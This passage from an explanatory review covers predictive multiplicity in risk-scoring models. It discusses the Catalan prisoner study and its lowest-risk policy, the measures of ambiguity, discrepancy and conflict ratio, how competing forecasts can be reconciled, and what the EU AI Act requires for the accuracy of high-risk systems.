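Singh and Castillo conclude that predictive multiplicity in their pool of 78 models is limited. Two random models disagree on 9% of test cases. But at least one model disagrees with the others on about 30% of cases. This share is the ambiguity, and it falls well inside the range of 4% to 53% reported in 2020. The 9% and 30% figures are consistent if two random models disagree on about 30% of the contested cases, as they would if 14 of the 78 models dissented in each. "Limited" fairly describes how often two models conflict, but it may understate how many prisoners the choice of model could affect.

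The true ambiguity could also be higher than 30%, because this search looked for models with small gaps between groups, whereas the 2020 programs looked for models that reverse predictions. Singh and Castillo say that checking whether any acceptable model would reverse a given prisoner's prediction would take a separate search for each person, which they leave to future work. Their solver ran for up to four hours on each starting model and two hours on each later search without proving any result optimal, although most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. "Within 1%" therefore means within 1% of the best model found, and a better one may exist.

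Singh and Castillo found less conflict than they expected from earlier work on COMPAS. They point out that the contested cases mostly lie near the decision line, and suggest that their constraints may also have reduced conflict. No weight could be negative, so a worse record could never lower a prisoner's score. This excludes negative weights like the one on juvenile misdemeanours in the COMPAS baseline. The models also had to have similar error rates across groups. The first constraint is a plausible cause. The second is harder to accept without a test, because Long and colleagues saw fairness interventions increase conflict. The test would require a comparable pool of models built without the constraints.

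### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, so one prediction of no return to prison is enough for a low-risk label. They base this rule on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Marx and colleagues mention a similar option for ambiguous predictions.

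| Test data, releases in 2019 | RisCanvi | Single SLIM model (average of ten) | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Labelled high-risk among those who did not return | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Labelled low-risk among those who returned | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single SLIM model, the policy raises accuracy by 6.6 points, but it also raises the false negative rate (the share of people who return to prison whom it labels low-risk) from 17.0% to 31.1%. About 29% of the people in the test data returned to prison, so the policy wrongly labels about 200 fewer people high-risk and almost 80 more people low-risk.

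The policy gains accuracy partly because low risk is the more common outcome, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge. Since 71% of these people did not return to prison, calling everyone low-risk would also be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for those who returned and those who did not, corrects for this. It rises by only 0.6 points, no more than the typical variation among the ten SLIM models. The policy also offsets a bias in the training data, which include people released between 2015 and 2018 only if they returned to prison, because the others had not yet been out for five years. A single model with a higher threshold for "high-risk" might achieve similar results.

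The policy had higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models or picking one at random for each prisoner, and it missed far fewer returning prisoners than RisCanvi. Singh and Castillo accept that it reduces public safety and argue that the institution should bear the burden of doubt when the consequence is punishment. The size of that reduction depends on the pool of models. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's minimum score but never raise it, so a more thorough search of the Rashomon set would produce more low-risk labels, including for people who go on to reoffend.

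## Reporting conflicting predictions or removing them

Marx and colleagues want developers to measure and report predictive multiplicity the way they do test error. For the COMPAS rearrest model, developers would report an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% alongside the test error of 33.4%. Marx and colleagues hope people who see these figures will think harder about which model to use, consider giving favourable predictions to those whose predictions conflict, or decide against using a model at all. They also believe the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the outcome.

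The paper does not explain how defendants would get a chance to object. Ambiguity is calculated from the training data, which covers people whose cases are already over, while future defendants have the most at stake. To give them that chance, a court would have to compare the predictions of competing models in each new case.

Marx and colleagues offer no general rule for resolving conflicts because predictive multiplicity can have different causes, such as the choice of features, a model class that does not fit the problem, or hidden groups in the population, and a single remedy is unlikely to suit them all. Some ways of choosing a model are also arbitrary. Developers often break ties by cross-validation error to find the model that will do best on new cases, but in the 100-point example all four classifiers do equally well on them.

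The harm a favourable prediction can do also varies. The Catalan policy of giving each prisoner the lowest score in the pool nearly doubled the share of returning prisoners labelled low-risk, compared with using a single model. A lender who approved every disputed application would lose money on some of them and leave some borrowers with debts they could not repay. These differences are a good reason to decide case by case, but doing so leaves developers with a lot of freedom, because the paper gives no level of ambiguity at which anyone should stop using a model.

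### Contradictory reasons for a refused loan

Conflicting predictions also undermine explanations, as the paper illustrates with lending. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and the bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, a change to her application that would have led to approval, such as an income of €40,000 instead of €35,000. If an equally accurate model would have approved her at €35,000, the explanation is still true of the bank's model, but it does not show that her income made her a bad risk, and someone could use the second model to explain why she deserved the loan.

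Marx and colleagues worry that such explanations can make a decision look better justified than it is. In fairwashing, for example, a company picks an explanation that makes its model look fairer than it is. If the bank also told the applicant that competing models give different predictions for her, she would know not to treat its explanation as conclusive.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun ran no experiment on credit data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* later covered seven datasets, including data on lending, medicine and criminal justice. In all seven, every person's estimated risk depended at least slightly on which competing model produced it. Credit risk estimates therefore vary across models that perform almost equally well, but this finding does not establish how many loan decisions would change.

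### Different risks behind the same label

A lender may want an estimated probability of default, not just a yes or no. Ambiguity and discrepancy, as the 2020 paper defines them, count only changes in the label, so they miss changes in probability that leave the label the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* gives an example with 400 points and two models of nearly equal quality. Both models give every point the same label, but one estimates a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. A lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest would offer this person very different terms depending on which model it used.

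Its authors, Jamelle Watson-Daniels, David Parkes and Ustun, therefore report a viable prediction range for each person, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model assigns. They also adapt the two older measures by counting a prediction as conflicting when it differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount. With that amount set at 20 percentage points and an error tolerance of 1%, they found:

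| Risk to predict | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnoea data, 95.8% of the estimates change by 20 points under at least one competing model. No single competing model changes more than 1.2% of them by that much, so it takes at least 80 models to account for the 95.8%.

The pattern across groups also changed. For rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African Americans. In the 2020 results for violent rearrest, it was far higher for African Americans than for Caucasians. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies predicted different outcomes and counted different kinds of conflict. But a developer cannot assume that the group with the most conflicting labels also has the most conflicting risk estimates.

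Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, also work with probabilities, but they measure the variation for each person separately. Their measure uses channel capacity, which in information theory is the limit on how much a received signal can reveal about the message sent. Here the message is the choice of model and the signal is the person's score. If all competing models give the same score, the score reveals nothing about which model produced it, and the more their scores differ, the more a score can reveal. Hsu and Calmon also use the measure to decide which conflicting models to show to the people concerned.

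### One dissenting model or an even split

Unlike ambiguity, the conflict ratio of Frohnapfel and colleagues distinguishes one dissenter among 500 models from a split of 250 to 250. It is the share of models in the Rashomon set that give a person the less common label:

c(x) = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that give person x each of the two labels. With one dissenter in 500 the ratio is 0.002, and with an even split it is 0.5, the maximum. Their summary measure for a whole dataset, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off δ. At a cut-off of zero it equals ordinary ambiguity, and at 0.4 it counts only people about whom more than 40% of the models dissent.

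A court could compute a conflict ratio for a new defendant before deciding the case, because the calculation doesn't require the outcome. This would make the 2020 advice on contesting predictions easier to follow. But while a partial pool of models gives a lower bound on ambiguity, it doesn't give one on the conflict ratio, which falls when a developer adds more models that agree with the majority, including near-copies of models already in the pool. When Frohnapfel and colleagues compared pools with complete lists of decision trees, the pools overestimated δ-ambiguity on two datasets and tended to underestimate it on a third. They point out that a complete list gives every tree equal weight, while a pool contains the kinds of tree that ordinary training tends to produce. The pool may be the more relevant comparison for a defendant, but using it makes the result depend on how the developer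 trains models.

### Using disagreement to correct both models

Marx and colleagues call the differences between competing models "irreconcilable" and compare them to the impossibility results in fairness research, which prove that a risk score generally cannot satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that two people who agree on the data cannot both keep models that differ substantially, because the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of the models.

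Their procedure applies to forecasts between 0 and 1. Suppose that two models differ by more than 0.2 for many people.

1. Separate the people for whom the first model's forecast is higher from those for whom the second's is, and take a group that is large enough to measure.
2. Within this group, the models' average forecasts are more than 0.2 apart. Compare both averages with the share of people for whom the outcome really occurred.
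3. At least one average must be wrong by more than 0.1. Shift that model's forecasts for the whole group until their average is right.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than 0.2 for only a small share of people, chosen in advance.

Each correction lowers the model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The reduction equals the group's share of the population times the square of the shift. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process has to end.

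The 100-point example shows what this can and cannot achieve. With +1 written as 1 and −1 as 0, the forecasts for two pairs of classifiers change as follows:

| Corner (25 points each) | True label | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ | h₀ and h₁ after reconciling | h₁ and h₂ after reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
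| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The classifiers h₀ and h₁ disagree at (0, 1) and (1, 1). At both corners h₀ forecasts 1 and h₁ forecasts 0, so the 50 points there form a single group. Half of them have the label +1, so both models are wrong by 0.5 on average and both move to 0.5. This halves their error and makes them agree, but a forecast of 0.5 favours neither label, so anyone who needs a yes or no must still choose one for these points. The data could have been used to choose the right label, because points at the same corner all have the same label, but the procedure stops as soon as the models agree. Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee only that the models agree, not that the forecasts are true.

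Reconciling the other pair, h₁ and h₂, removes all their errors. The forecast of h₂ is higher than that of h₁ at (0, 1) and lower at (1, 0), so each corner forms its own group. The procedure corrects h₁ at the first corner and h₂ at the second. Of the six possible pairs, two reach zero error in this way and four stop at 0.125. Even after h₀ and h₁ have both been revised to 0.5, reconciling the result with h₂ and then with h₃ removes the remaining errors.

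The two papers are compatible because no straight line can produce that error-free result. Marx and colleagues measure conflict within a fixed class of models. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity arises from the restriction to such a class, and their corrected models can fall outside it. "Irreconcilable" therefore fairly describes the four linear classifiers, but it is too strong as a claim about what can be determined from the data. A developer may still have good reasons to stay within the class. A linear classifier with a few weights is easy to inspect, whereas a reconciled model consists of the original plus a series of corrections that depend on where it disagreed with another model.

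Two models may still disagree about some people after they have been reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% for whom this happens. They cannot tell what his true probability is, but since few people are in his position, an institution can send his case to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is better for him. Marx and colleagues also suggest favourable predictions, but few institutions could offer them at an ambiguity of 44%. Reconciling the models first would reduce the number of people who need this remedy. However, the 1% refers only to these two models, and a third might disagree with both. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 also count as agreement, although a cut-off at 0.5 would turn them into opposite decisions.

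### Reconciliation on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the first large test of the procedure in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), applying it 4,517 times across five datasets, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records. They paired models with similar squared error whose forecasts differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. The procedure never took more than seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was in the hundreds or thousands. On the test data, disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and the median squared error fell on every dataset.

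A Rashomon set usually has many more than two models, and the result then depends on the order in which they are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a collection of models one at a time, the final squared error on an income dataset was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On COMPAS, the remaining ambiguity and discrepancy (in versions adapted to forecasts) differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. A developer who reconciles models to avoid an arbitrary choice among them may therefore still have to pick the order arbitrarily.

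Averaging the forecasts sometimes gave a lower squared error than reconciling them. The main advantage of reconciliation was that it withstood bad models. When Behzad and colleagues replaced models with random guesses, two or three replacements were enough to seriously damage a majority vote. Reconciliation kept giving better predictions until no real model was left.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start by correcting the pairs of models that disagree most, and accept a correction only if it lowers the squared error on data set aside for this purpose. They tested this on 25 models per dataset and counted how often two models' predictions differed by more than 0.05. On COMPAS, this rate fell by 99.77%, while accuracy was 0.73% lower than with a simple average of the models. On a dataset about travel to work, disagreement fell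 by 96% and accuracy rose by 2.6%. The small loss on COMPAS is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that each corrected model has a lower squared error, but not that it labels more cases correctly than the average.

Agreement did less to bring forecasts closer to real outcomes. Haghighat and colleagues compared each person's forecast with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in the data they had set aside. On COMPAS, reconciliation reduced the average gap by only 2%. Reconciliation cannot detect an error that all the models share, such as underestimating the risk for the same kind of person. A separate method that adjusts each model to the outcomes of similar people reduced the gap by 8% but lowered accuracy by 1.8%.

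A developer who measures ambiguity only after reconciling the models will find very little, even if many people now have a forecast close to 0.5. Ambiguity measured before reconciliation is a better guide to how much the original decisions depended on the choice of model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Marx and colleagues treat reporting as good practice. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that it could also help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk systems such as those used in education and employment. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

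Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define accuracy. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires them to tell deployers, "when appropriate", about the system's "performance regarding specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that an accuracy figure for a whole dataset is not enough. They argue that if models with nearly equal accuracy split evenly on a job applicant, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that applicant, however accurate they are overall.

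The Act's wording supports this less firmly than Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest. In the Act as published in 2024, both phrases about "specific persons" continue "or groups of persons", which they omit when quoting it. A provider could therefore argue that separate accuracy figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are sufficient. The quoted provisions do not mention competing models, and Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess. They present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply.

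A low conflict ratio also does not guarantee accuracy. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* points out that models can agree about a person and all be wrong. A deployer who sent only disputed cases to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose going further than the law requires. They want providers to give deployers a tool for computing the conflict ratio of every person the system assesses, because the provider may not know in advance who these people will be. A small stored set of alternative models could be enough for this. Deployers would then involve a human whenever the conflict was high, which Frohnapfel and colleagues say exceeds deployers' current obligations.

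When they wrote, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment was pending and has since become law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include education and employment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

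One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply, so these standards will largely determine how providers measure accuracy. They were originally due in April 2025, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, and it is not yet clear whether they will require any figures on individuals.
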